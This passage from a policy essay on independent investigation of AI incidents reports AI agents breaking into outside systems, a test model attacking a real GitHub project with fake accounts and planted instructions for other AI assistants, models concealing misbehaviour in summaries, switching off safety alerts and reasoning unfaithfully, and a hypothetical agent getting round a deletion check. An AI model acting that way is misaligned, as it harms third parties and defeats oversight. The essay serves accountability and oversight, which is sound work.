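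The reply is weaker on storage. A company must keep records of many harmless conversations to have records of the few harmful ones, and thieves may steal those records or litigants may demand them. A company would expose fewer people if it kept records only briefly and stopped deleting them as soon as someone suspected an incident, but it would lose the evidence of any incident that nobody noticed in time.

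Another objection is that access could expose trade secrets. Training methods and data are expensive to develop, and a rival could learn from a detailed account of them. OpenAI based its redactions of the outside report partly on this argument, but the argument supports limiting publication more than limiting inspection. An AI body could see everything and have the final say on publication, as the NTSB does. Leaks could carry criminal penalties, and staff could have to wait before working for a competitor. Leaks would still be possible, which is a reason to keep the weights themselves on site.

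### Keeping evidence long enough

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around restrictions on an Australian government portal and read non-public files. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the access occurred on June 18 and Services Australia learned of it on September 10, 84 days later. TechRadar compares this with the 72 days Anthropic took to find the false police tip and the roughly four months Google took to confirm that its Gemini model was responsible for a breach in May.

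According to Darinor, OpenAI by default keeps records for 30 days for customers who connect to its models through software, and some customers have terms under which it keeps none. On a 30-day schedule, the records of the Philadelphia tip would have been deleted six weeks before anyone looked. Keeping records for six months would have covered all three incidents, but not the January break-in that Anthropic discovered in August only because the transcripts still existed.

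The records must also be difficult to alter. One method stores each log entry with a hash of the entry before it, so that changing one entry breaks the chain from that point on. If someone outside the company holds copies of the latest hash, insiders cannot rebuild the chain undetected. These methods protect entries only after they are recorded. If an agent disguises a command before it is logged, the chain preserves the disguised version, and investigators still need the log of the system that received the command.

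Companies have reason to withdraw a dangerous model at once, and withdrawal can preserve evidence or destroy it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI locked down the main model involved, which preserved the weights but left the investigators unable to test them. It would be better to keep a sealed copy, with the software and settings needed to run it, and let an outside body open it under agreed safeguards. The settings matter because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, the same input may produce different behavior if the random seed, the documents or the route through the provider's systems has changed.

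On October 16, 2026, the US federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published guidance that covers much of this topic. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision.

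National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that companies should preserve weights, intermediate checkpoints, test environments and network logs as far as an investigation requires. They should also keep records of the actions their systems blocked, which could show what an agent tried before it succeeded. Logs should be time-stamped, tamper-resistant and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's steps and reasoning. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the one under investigation should cross-check them. The OpenAI inquiry would not have met that last standard, because it used one of the two models involved in the breach to analyze it.

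The same guidance tells companies to shut down affected agents, rebuild compromised environments and check similar agents for the same problem. Those steps are sensible, but an engineer who rebuilds a server before copying it will erase much of what the guidance asks the company to keep. Before restarting, the company should replay the incident to check that its new controls would have caught it. It should also share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties, who could then compare them with their own logs.

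The National Law Review article expects courts to use these practices as a benchmark for what a reasonable company would do, which could give voluntary advice some legal force. It also warns that the preservation advice may conflict with deletion schedules and privacy duties, and that the guidance does not address legal privilege. It suggests running investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to protect them from disclosure. A company could then refuse to share its findings with an outside investigator who lacks the NTSB's right to privileged reviews.

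TechRadar objects that the victims fall outside the guidance's main audience, because none of the companies or agencies that rogue agents had reached were training or testing such systems at the time. The monitoring advice also leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems. More detailed advice may follow, as NIST plans to revise its standard guide to incident response and examine how its guidance on log management should cover forensic evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

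### What the law already allows

The EU AI Act contains the most developed legal powers to obtain evidence. It has separate provisions for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, and for general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT.

| Articles | What they provide | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 19 and 26 | High-risk systems must record events automatically; providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | Originally August 2, 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed December 2, 2027 at the latest for listed uses, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
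| 18 | Providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation for ten years | As above |
| 74 | National authorities get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and to its source code if other checks fall short | August 2, 2026, though with limited effect until the duties above apply |
| 91 and 92 | The Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, and can test the model itself | August 2, 2026; the developers' own duties began on August 2, 2025 |

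Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, also protects evidence. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is the closest existing counterpart to the American rule against disturbing aircraft wreckage.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act would matter most after an incident like the Hugging Face breach. The Commission may request access to a model through its API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and may appoint independent experts to run the tests. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The article does not mention weights, so a developer might dispute a demand for a copy of them, but a request to run tests on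 the developer's premises would clearly fit the wording.

These powers have limits for an accident investigator. The Commission may use Article 92 to check compliance when documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, but it has no duty to publish an account of what happened. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI could argue that Article 92 did not cover the unreleased prototype behind most of the attack. That would be harder to argue for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

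American authorities have to use general legal powers to obtain AI developers' records. Prosecutors can subpoena them when they suspect a crime, and the Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to supply documents for its consumer protection and competition work. The FTC has opened an inquiry into AI developers, according to Tom's Guide. California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents, but not to hand over the related transcripts or model weights.

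## What it means to find the cause of an AI system's behavior

An investigation body could have every log, transcript and checkpoint from an incident and still have to decide what counts as the cause. Under the U.S. Code, the NTSB must establish the "facts, circumstances, and cause or probable cause" of an accident. Aviation investigators often find a departure from a design or a rule, such as a cracked fan blade or a skipped checklist. When an AI agent misbehaves, there may be no such departure, because the chips ran the program correctly, the model produced text that its weights made likely, and no design specifies what the weights should have been.

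Safety boards have investigated machines that worked as designed, such as Uber's software in Tempe, which waited one second before braking. An engineer could explain why it waited. But training sets a language model's weights automatically, and no engineer can identify the weights that made it attack a stranger's project.

### Four answers to one question

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident while testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to approved organizations. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In one run, after its attempts failed, it attacked a real software project on the public platform GitHub. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, and planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. The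 attack did not succeed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

"Why did it do that?" has at least four answers here.

| Kind of answer | In the AISI incident | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The event that set it off | The model had run out of ways to solve the exercise and came across a real software project | Runs resumed from just before that moment |
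| The conditions of use | Open internet access, disabled safeguards, and an exercise that AISI had set up wrongly, with no apparent solution | Runs of the same exercise with one condition changed |
| What training taught the model | Possibly a tendency to finish the task at other people's expense | Comparisons with other models; training records |
| The organization's decisions | AISI chose the permissive conditions and did not tell the model to avoid manipulating people | Documents and interviews |

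AISI said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions, according to Cyber Daily. UK AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions to find out what they can do, according to its *Incident Report*.

All four answers can be true together, and each identifies a different person who could have prevented the attack. The organizations involved therefore have reason to prefer some answers. A developer will favor explanations based on the conditions of use, as Anthropic did in July after its own break-ins. A tester will favor explanations based on the model's training. AISI's October analysis covers only the model's conduct, although AISI had already described its own mistakes in August.

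### A framework borrowed from the study of human error

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, published in 2025, adapts the methods aviation uses to study human error. It sorts possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors are features that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the feedback and learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions sent with every request) and the scaffolding (the paper's word for the harness). Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as how someone worded the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it received. Cognitive errors are the flaws closest to the harm. An agent may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out a sound plan wrongly. The paper treats these as observable flaws in what the agent produced and does not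 claim that the agent has a humanlike mind.

The categories form a chain because the system and its context lead to the cognitive errors. They also overlap: a badly chosen training reward, for example, is part of the system but also encodes a task. The paper recommends putting such a factor in whichever category best suggests a fix.

The framework is most useful for showing investigators what they don't know. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public record shows that Copilot's scaffolding did not filter out the email, but not whether the model failed to recognize that the instructions were untrusted or recognized it and complied anyway. These errors have different remedies, and investigators need the model's written reasoning to tell them apart.

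The framework has no separate category for a company's decisions. In the aviation scheme the paper cites as an example, organizational influences and poor supervision are the top two of four levels. The AI framework includes them only through their results, such as a vague prompt or an overly broad permission. An investigation body would probably want to restore both categories, as the Tempe findings on Uber's organization suggest.

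### A deleted database

In a hypothetical incident, an AI agent doing maintenance for a company that hosts online shops deletes one shop's live order database. The database was called "orders_old" because staff had gone back to it after a failed upgrade and never renamed it.

| Time | Entry | Where investigators find it | Factor it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days earlier | New model version, trained with higher scores for finishing without asking the user | Developer's change log | System: feedback in training |
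| 09:00 | Standing instruction to complete maintenance without interrupting staff | System prompt | System: prompt |
| 09:01 | Request to "clear out the old databases" because space is short | User prompt | Contextual: vague task |
| 09:02 | The agent's account can delete live databases as well as copies | Access settings | Contextual: excessive access |
| 09:04 | A list of databases with names and sizes, but no dates of last use | Tool response | Contextual: incomplete information |
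| 09:05 | "orders_old is the previous version, safe to remove" | Written reasoning | Cognitive: conclusion from too little information |
| 09:06 | The check that asks staff to confirm deletions does not run, because the agent put the command inside a script | Harness log | System: faulty scaffolding |
| 09:06 | Deletion of "orders_old", with no attempt to archive it first | Transcript and the database server's own log | Cognitive: poor choice among options |
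| 09:31 | The shop reports that its orders have disappeared | Support record | None; this is the harm |

Each entry is evidence that a factor was present, but not that it mattered. The change log shows that the developer changed the training, but the previous version might have deleted the database too. No entry explains why nobody renamed the database or who gave the agent permission to delete live data, so investigators would have to ask the staff.

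Investigators don't need an experiment to establish that the agent's permissions were a factor, because the deletion could not have happened if its account had lacked the right to delete live databases. The name and the new model version only changed how likely the deletion was, and investigators have to run the agent again to measure by how much.

### Running it again

Suppose investigators rebuild the company's system as it was at 09:04 and run the agent from that point, fifty times with nothing changed and fifty times with each of two changes.

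| Condition | Deletions in 50 runs | Rate | Change in rate, with 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 20 | 40% | |
| Database renamed "orders_current" | 6 | 12% | 28 points lower (12 to 44 lower) |
| Previous model version | 15 | 30% | 10 points lower (29 lower to 9 higher) |

The interval comes from the usual formula for the difference between two rates. For the name it is

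0.28 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 50 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 50) ≈ 0.28 ± 0.16.

The name clearly mattered. The model update may have mattered too, but with fifty runs each the investigators cannot tell its effect from chance. If the two rates stayed the same over 500 runs each, the interval would narrow to between 4 and 16 points, and they could identify the update as a factor.

The rates also give some meaning to the word "probable". If 40 runs in 100 end in deletion under the misleading name and only 12 under the clear one, then at least 28 of those 40 deletions, or 70 percent, depended on the name. Allowing for sampling error, that estimate ranges from about a third to nearly nine-tenths. Nobody can tell whether the deletion in the actual incident depended on the name.

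Without the fifty unchanged runs, an investigator who renamed the database and saw 44 safe runs out of 50 might credit the new name with all 44, although 30 would have been safe anyway. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses the same control to test how well AI models diagnose other agents' failures. It restores the exact state before a chosen step, substitutes one corrected action and lets the agent continue five times. It then subtracts the success rate of runs that replay the agent's original action. On 62 failures, the best model raised the success rate by 51.3 points. For five of the failures, no model found a repair. Canale and Soulis warn that an action can repair a run without correcting the earliest cause of its failure.

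AISI used the same approach on its own incident. During a long run, an agent periodically summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code, added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools. With about four such statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside its task. With sixteen, it still attacked in every run. When they also inserted a section reading DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12 percent), though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

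The result counts heavily against the most innocent explanation, that the model attacked because it had too little evidence that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning". They listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 gave such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability does not explain them.

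When investigators have no training records, comparing models can indicate whether training matters. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios of the same type. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. The models faced the same circumstances, so something about the models made the difference.

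XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because it recognized the test. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to note that the exercise might be a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of runs. Aircraft accident boards have not had to consider whether an aircraft performed differently because it was being tested.

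A replay can also mislead if the restored state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved an agent's environment at 24 points and restored it from copies with identical hashes. The restored runs always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed at random 5 percent of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The copies had left out the position of a random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. The practical damage is unknown, because the final outcomes matched anyway and the test used a fixed program in place of a model. Investigators still need to check at least some replays against the original record, since comparing replays only with each other would have missed this error.

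### Training records and the model's internals

A search of training records can show whether similar behavior occurred before the incident and how often. OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes wrote instructions into its summaries to conceal mistakes or misbehavior. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives the rate as 2.15 percent of the summaries OpenAI monitored, compared with 0.27 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Such figures show that a tendency existed before release and can become less common from one model to the next, but they don't show what caused it.

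The most obvious explanation for an AI system's behavior is that training rewarded it. OpenAI found some evidence for this after the Hugging Face breach. But in another case, an unreleased model added instructions to 27 of its own summaries, including one that told its successor to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI saw no evident reward advantage that would explain this. When investigators find no such reward, they have documented the behavior but still don't know where it came from.

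Researchers can also look inside the model. In activation patching, they take two runs that differ in one respect, copy some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and see whether the behavior carries over. This requires two closely matched runs, which agents seldom provide. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied agents that try to use web page elements that do not exist. Removing the valid action an agent had chosen, to provoke the error for comparison, worked only 38 percent of the time. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same element in only 28 percent of pairs and were mostly on different pages. The method therefore suits a single decision, such as the agent's choice at 09:05 in the invented case, better than a run lasting days.

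### How far to trust written reasoning

An AI system's written reasoning is the evidence that most resembles a cockpit voice recording. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, argues that systems that reason in human language offer a unique opportunity for safety work, because people can read the reasoning for signs that the system intends to misbehave. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the AISI incident at all without the written reasoning.

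Models don't always disclose what influenced their answers, however. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models test questions with hints to the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hints.

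These figures probably overstate the problem. Exame also describes a July 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can influence a model's written reasoning without being mentioned in it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures.

Newer models can also do more without writing anything down. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, with no written working. The previous best was on problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In AISI's tests, recent models were also better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models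 do this in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Reasoning can mislead a reader even when it is complete. In one simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the drop in detection, and that in other tests reading the reasoning helped monitors. A plausible excuse may be enough to mislead a monitor. Anthropic similarly judged that, in one of its own incidents, its monitor would probably have passed over Mythos 5's conduct because the model's invalid reasoning appeared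 to justify it.

Investigators can question a model after an incident, but it does not remember the incident as a pilot would. It produces a new answer from whatever text the questioner supplies. When Anthropic questioned Claude Opus 4.6 after the January break-in, the model answered 79 percent of the time that the victim's machine had been built for the exercise and 21 percent of the time that it was a real machine but still part of the exercise, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. It never gave the correct answer, that the machine probably belonged to an unrelated third party. Mythos 5 often gave the right answer to direct questions and attacked anyway, so even a correct answer is poor evidence of why a model acted.

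If an agent wrote in its reasoning that a target was real and then attacked it, investigators have strong evidence that the information was available to it. An innocent explanation in the same transcript is much weaker evidence, since the model might have written it whether or not it was true, and the absence of any explanation is weaker still. Developers may be able to make written reasoning more informative to monitors. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that did this, including in models whose reasoning earlier training had degraded. Access to the model's internals may also help. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, found that how much a monitor could detect depended more on the task and on the monitor's access to those internals than on whether the model reasoned in words.

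### Recommendations without a full explanation

Skeptics can fairly say that nobody can yet identify the cause of a trained model's behavior, even with full access to the model and its records. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened and switched off alerts in a system meant to flag misbehaving models. OpenAI had the weights, the training records and the staff, but said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). After an April 2025 update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, OpenAI's best explanation was that several training changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. If that is typical, there may be no single training decision that a board could name as the cause.

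Disagreement among investigators makes the problem worse. Anthropic and AISI drew different conclusions about the newer models even though they shared unredacted transcripts. Sidhu and colleagues observe that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently because the categories overlap and serve different purposes. A board that voted on a probable cause under these conditions could give a guess undeserved official standing.

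Safety boards often recommend sound changes without knowing the full cause. The NTSB never learned why a Ford module recorded nothing of the San Antonio crash, but it still had good grounds to ask for a rule on recording. UK AISI did not need to know why Mythos 5 attacked before AISI could stop giving models open internet access by default in its cyber tests. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". In the invented case, the hosting company can immediately withdraw the agent's permission to delete live databases, whatever the replays show.

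This reply is convincing for testers and deployers, who control what an agent can reach. It is less convincing for anyone who buys an agent so that it can act on the open internet, and least convincing for developers. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training that favored finishing tasks led to Mythos 5's conduct, but they describe their evidence as relatively indirect because they lacked the training details and experiments they would need to be confident. On that evidence, a board could recommend that Anthropic preserve its training records and test the suspicion by retraining, but it could not responsibly tell Anthropic which part of the training to change.

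## Independence from developers, regulators and politicians

An investigation body's independence matters most when the evidence leaves several causes open, as it did after the Mythos 5 attack, because people with a stake in the answer can then press for the cause that suits them. Independence means separate protection from developers, regulators and politicians, and a body can have one of these protections without the others.

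Independence from the developer means the company under investigation cannot choose the questions, hold back evidence or edit the findings. The company has the records and may face lawsuits over the same events, so it has the means and a motive to shape the result. The researchers who went to OpenAI in the summer of 2026 had little of this independence, because OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact their report.

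Independence from the regulator means that agencies that wrote the rules, approved the system or supervised the tests have no say over the findings, because their own decisions may be among the causes. The NTSB could blame the FAA for the Washington collision because the FAA had no vote on the findings. A similar conflict has already arisen in AI. The UK AI Security Institute is not a regulator, but it set up the exercise in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, and then investigated the incident itself. To its credit, it published its mistakes, but an outside board could have questioned the responsible staff without being their employer.

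Independence from the sitting government means that political leaders cannot stop an inquiry, delay a report or dismiss investigators to avoid an awkward finding. Governments buy AI systems, promote domestic developers and sometimes quarrel with them, so a report on a serious incident can embarrass or please an administration. The administration's interests can also differ from the regulator's. For example, a new president may welcome a board's finding that blames an agency run by the previous president's appointees.

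A body can lose any of these protections without anyone giving an order. Its funding can weaken them, whether it comes as a developer's free computing credits or as a yearly budget that the White House proposes. So can a lack of expertise, because investigators who need the developer's engineers to interpret the evidence may see only what those engineers point out. The influence of investigators' future job prospects is harder to control. A handful of companies build the leading models and pay far more than a government can, so an investigator who offends two or three of them may lose access to most of the best jobs in the field. US law bars former officials from representing anyone before the government on a specific case they handled, but it doesn't stop them from joining the company they investigated.

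### A review board for computer security

The United States has already tried a body like the NTSB for software incidents. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in May 2021 and placed it in the Department of Homeland Security, without subpoena power. Its 15 members included officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and private experts from companies such as Google and Verizon. All of them had other jobs, which a witness criticized at a January 2024 hearing (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024).

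Biden's order told the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had entered several federal departments, including Homeland Security. The board instead began with Log4j, a flaw in free software used around the world, and never reviewed SolarWinds. Officials argued, correctly, that others had already studied the attack. But Homeland Security housed the board and supplied its chair, which left a suspicion that the department was avoiding scrutiny, and a fully separate body would not have raised that suspicion.

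The board's second review covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers who extorted well-known companies. The Federal Communications Commission cited it when warning mobile carriers about criminals who take over people's phone numbers. John Miller, of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for 80 large technology companies, told the senators that much of the report repeated other people's recommendations. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a small cybersecurity company, complained that the two reviews amounted to advice the industry already knew, such as installing updates and using better login checks.

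### How Microsoft corrected its account

The third review was the board's best. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge access credentials and read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. On September 6, Microsoft said the hackers had most likely obtained the key from a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It said staff had moved the file to a less protected network that the hackers could reach.

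After the board asked about the evidence, Microsoft acknowledged to it in November that the post was inaccurate, because the company had never found a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft did not correct the post until March 12, 2024, when the board was finishing its review and had repeatedly asked whether the company planned to do so. In its report, released on April 2, the board wrote that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. It also judged that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate.

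For six months, readers of Microsoft's post would have mistaken a guess for the probable cause. The correction is strong evidence that an outside body can make a company's account more accurate, even without a subpoena. But the board relied on Microsoft to answer its questions. Microsoft is a major supplier to the federal government, and a company with less federal business could have stopped replying.

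The board also had to manage a conflict of interest in the Microsoft review. Its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing, so another member, Dmitri Alperovitch, served as acting deputy chair. Such substitutions work when only one or two members have a conflict. They would be harder in AI, where most of the people who know how leading models are trained work for a developer or one of its competitors.

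### The bill and the Senate hearing

In 2023 the Biden administration asked Congress to put the board into law. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, which would have strengthened the board's independence in some ways but left it weak in others.

| What the bill provided | Effect on independence |
|---|---|
| Private members could not work on matters in which their employer had a financial interest | Protects against companies, including competitors of the one under review |
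| The chair could issue subpoenas, with a two-thirds vote that excluded private members | Gives the board power over companies, but leaves its use to government officials |
| Subpoenas could not reach government agencies, or their employees about official duties | Leaves the board dependent on the goodwill of regulators |
| The board could open a review by a two-thirds vote, without waiting for the president or the Secretary of Homeland Security | Protects against a government that would prefer no review |
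| The Secretary appointed the members, received the report and could share only portions of it | Gives the government of the day control over members and publication |
| Private members served two-year terms without pay | Means that their income must come from elsewhere |

An AI body with these rules could have compelled a developer to hand over transcripts but could not have compelled the government's own testers to explain a faulty exercise. The bill also applied federal ethics laws to the private members, including limits on what officials may do after they leave office.

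At the January 2024 hearing, Wheeler argued that the review board needed full-time investigators. If the NTSB worked like the review board, she said, its investigators would be the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and Delta's chief revenue officer. She wanted subpoena power for an independent board but not for the existing one, because companies could use it against competitors and officials could use it to regulate indirectly. She also opposed the bill's security clearance requirement because it would shrink an already small pool of experts.

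Miller thought a subpoena power was premature while the cybersecurity agency was still writing rules for mandatory incident reports. He worried that it would damage the agency's cooperative relationship with industry. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, replied in effect that incident reports and investigations do different jobs, since a report may only identify an incident, and the board has to examine the details.

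Herr thought a board with no possible conflicts of interest would be so detached from the industry that its work would be nearly meaningless. He proposed a core of full-time members, with other experts replacing anyone who had to step aside. This seems to be the most workable suggestion for AI, because it keeps current technical knowledge available without giving control of the inquiry to people who still have an employer to protect.

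Congress had not passed the bill when the administration changed. On January 20, 2025, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the review board, saying he wanted to stop the misuse of resources. The board was examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that had penetrated major American telephone companies, and the dismissals ended that inquiry before the board published any findings.

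The bill would probably not have saved the members from removal. It set no limits on removing them, and the power to appoint an official normally includes the power to remove that official unless a statute provides otherwise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). But the Secretary would have had to replace them. The bill required at least seven federal members and allowed at most one more federal member than private members, so the board needed at least 13 people. The obligation to appoint a new board has some value, although the bill set no deadline.

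### The Chemical Safety Board's fight for money

A board established by Congress is harder to abolish, as the Chemical Safety Board has shown. Congress created the board in 1990, modeling it on the NTSB, because it thought existing agencies investigated major chemical accidents poorly. The board did not begin work until 1998. It has fewer than 50 employees and has issued more than 1,000 recommendations.

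President Trump has repeatedly proposed eliminating funding for the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, arguing that it duplicates the work of other agencies. *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (WTOP News, 2026) quotes Jordan Barab, a former federal workplace safety official, who disagrees. Barab says the board, unlike the regulators, can look into tired workers, postponed maintenance and other causes that no rule covers.

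The agencies' work overlaps somewhat, since several may visit the same site and collect the same records. But the board has criticized the administration's plan to loosen the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) rules on preventing chemical accidents. If the EPA took over the board's work, it would be investigating accidents that its own rules might have prevented.

Congress has kept the Chemical Safety Board running each time its survival was threatened. In May 2026, a tank failure at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killed 11 people, and the board began investigating within a day. Soon afterward, a House committee considered cutting the board's budget from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board Amid Longview Disaster*. Former board member Catherine Sandoval said the smaller sum would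 not be enough to keep the existing staff. KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reported that the committee instead approved $14 million for 2027, leaving the full House and Senate to decide.

The board has survived, but it is not secure. In May 2026, a congresswoman from the Longview area said that the board, which has five seats, had three vacancies, according to Common Dreams' *'Profits Over Safety'*. A president who cannot close a board can still leave its seats empty, and experienced investigators may hesitate to join an agency whose funding is at risk every autumn. That uncertainty would be a serious handicap for an AI body that has to compete with developers' salaries.

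### The NTSB removals and the Supreme Court

Until 2025, the NTSB seemed to have the firmest protection. By law, its members serve five-year terms and the president can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On May 5, 2025, the White House fired Alvin Brown, the board's vice chair, in an email that gave no reason. Experts could not recall a similar firing at the agency, according to the Associated Press' *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026).

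On March 6, 2026, the White House also dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican who had been a public face of the investigation into the Washington collision. It later accused him of drinking on the job, harassing staff, misusing resources and missing at least half the board's meetings. Inman denies all of this and calls his removal a "political hit job", according to FlightGlobal's *Firing of NTSB member Todd Inman comes amid battle in Washington*. He had recently questioned whether ADS-B In was ready while Congress was debating whether to require it, but nobody has shown that his doubts led to his dismissal.

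There is also no public evidence that either removal changed a finding. In January 2026, more than eight months after Brown's dismissal, the board blamed the FAA for the collision. The effect on the board's composition is clearer. The NTSB normally has three members from the president's party and two from the other, but Inman's dismissal left it evenly divided, with the president able to appoint a third Republican, according to Fortune (2026). In August, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reported that another departure would leave three members unless someone new took a seat by October 2. The board needs three members to vote, so losing one more could then have stopped it from voting.

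The legal protection has since ended. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that Congress could not restrict the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. The commission writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. The majority considered these executive powers, and held that anyone who uses the president's power must answer to the president. It overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners. On the same day, a narrower majority let a Federal Reserve governor stay in office, treating the central bank as a historical exception, according to DLA Piper (2026).

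The NTSB makes no transport rules, and Chief Judge Edwards wrote in a 1999 appeals court opinion that it does not function as a traditional regulator or court. Democracy Forward's *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025), filed for a board member fired by President Trump, argues that members hold no substantial executive power and that Congress meant to insulate them from political pressure. Judge Dabney Friedrich rejected the argument on October 31, 2026, holding that NTSB members do wield executive power and can therefore be dismissed at will, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. Moore (2026), *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim*, reported that she counted accident investigation itself as an executive function.

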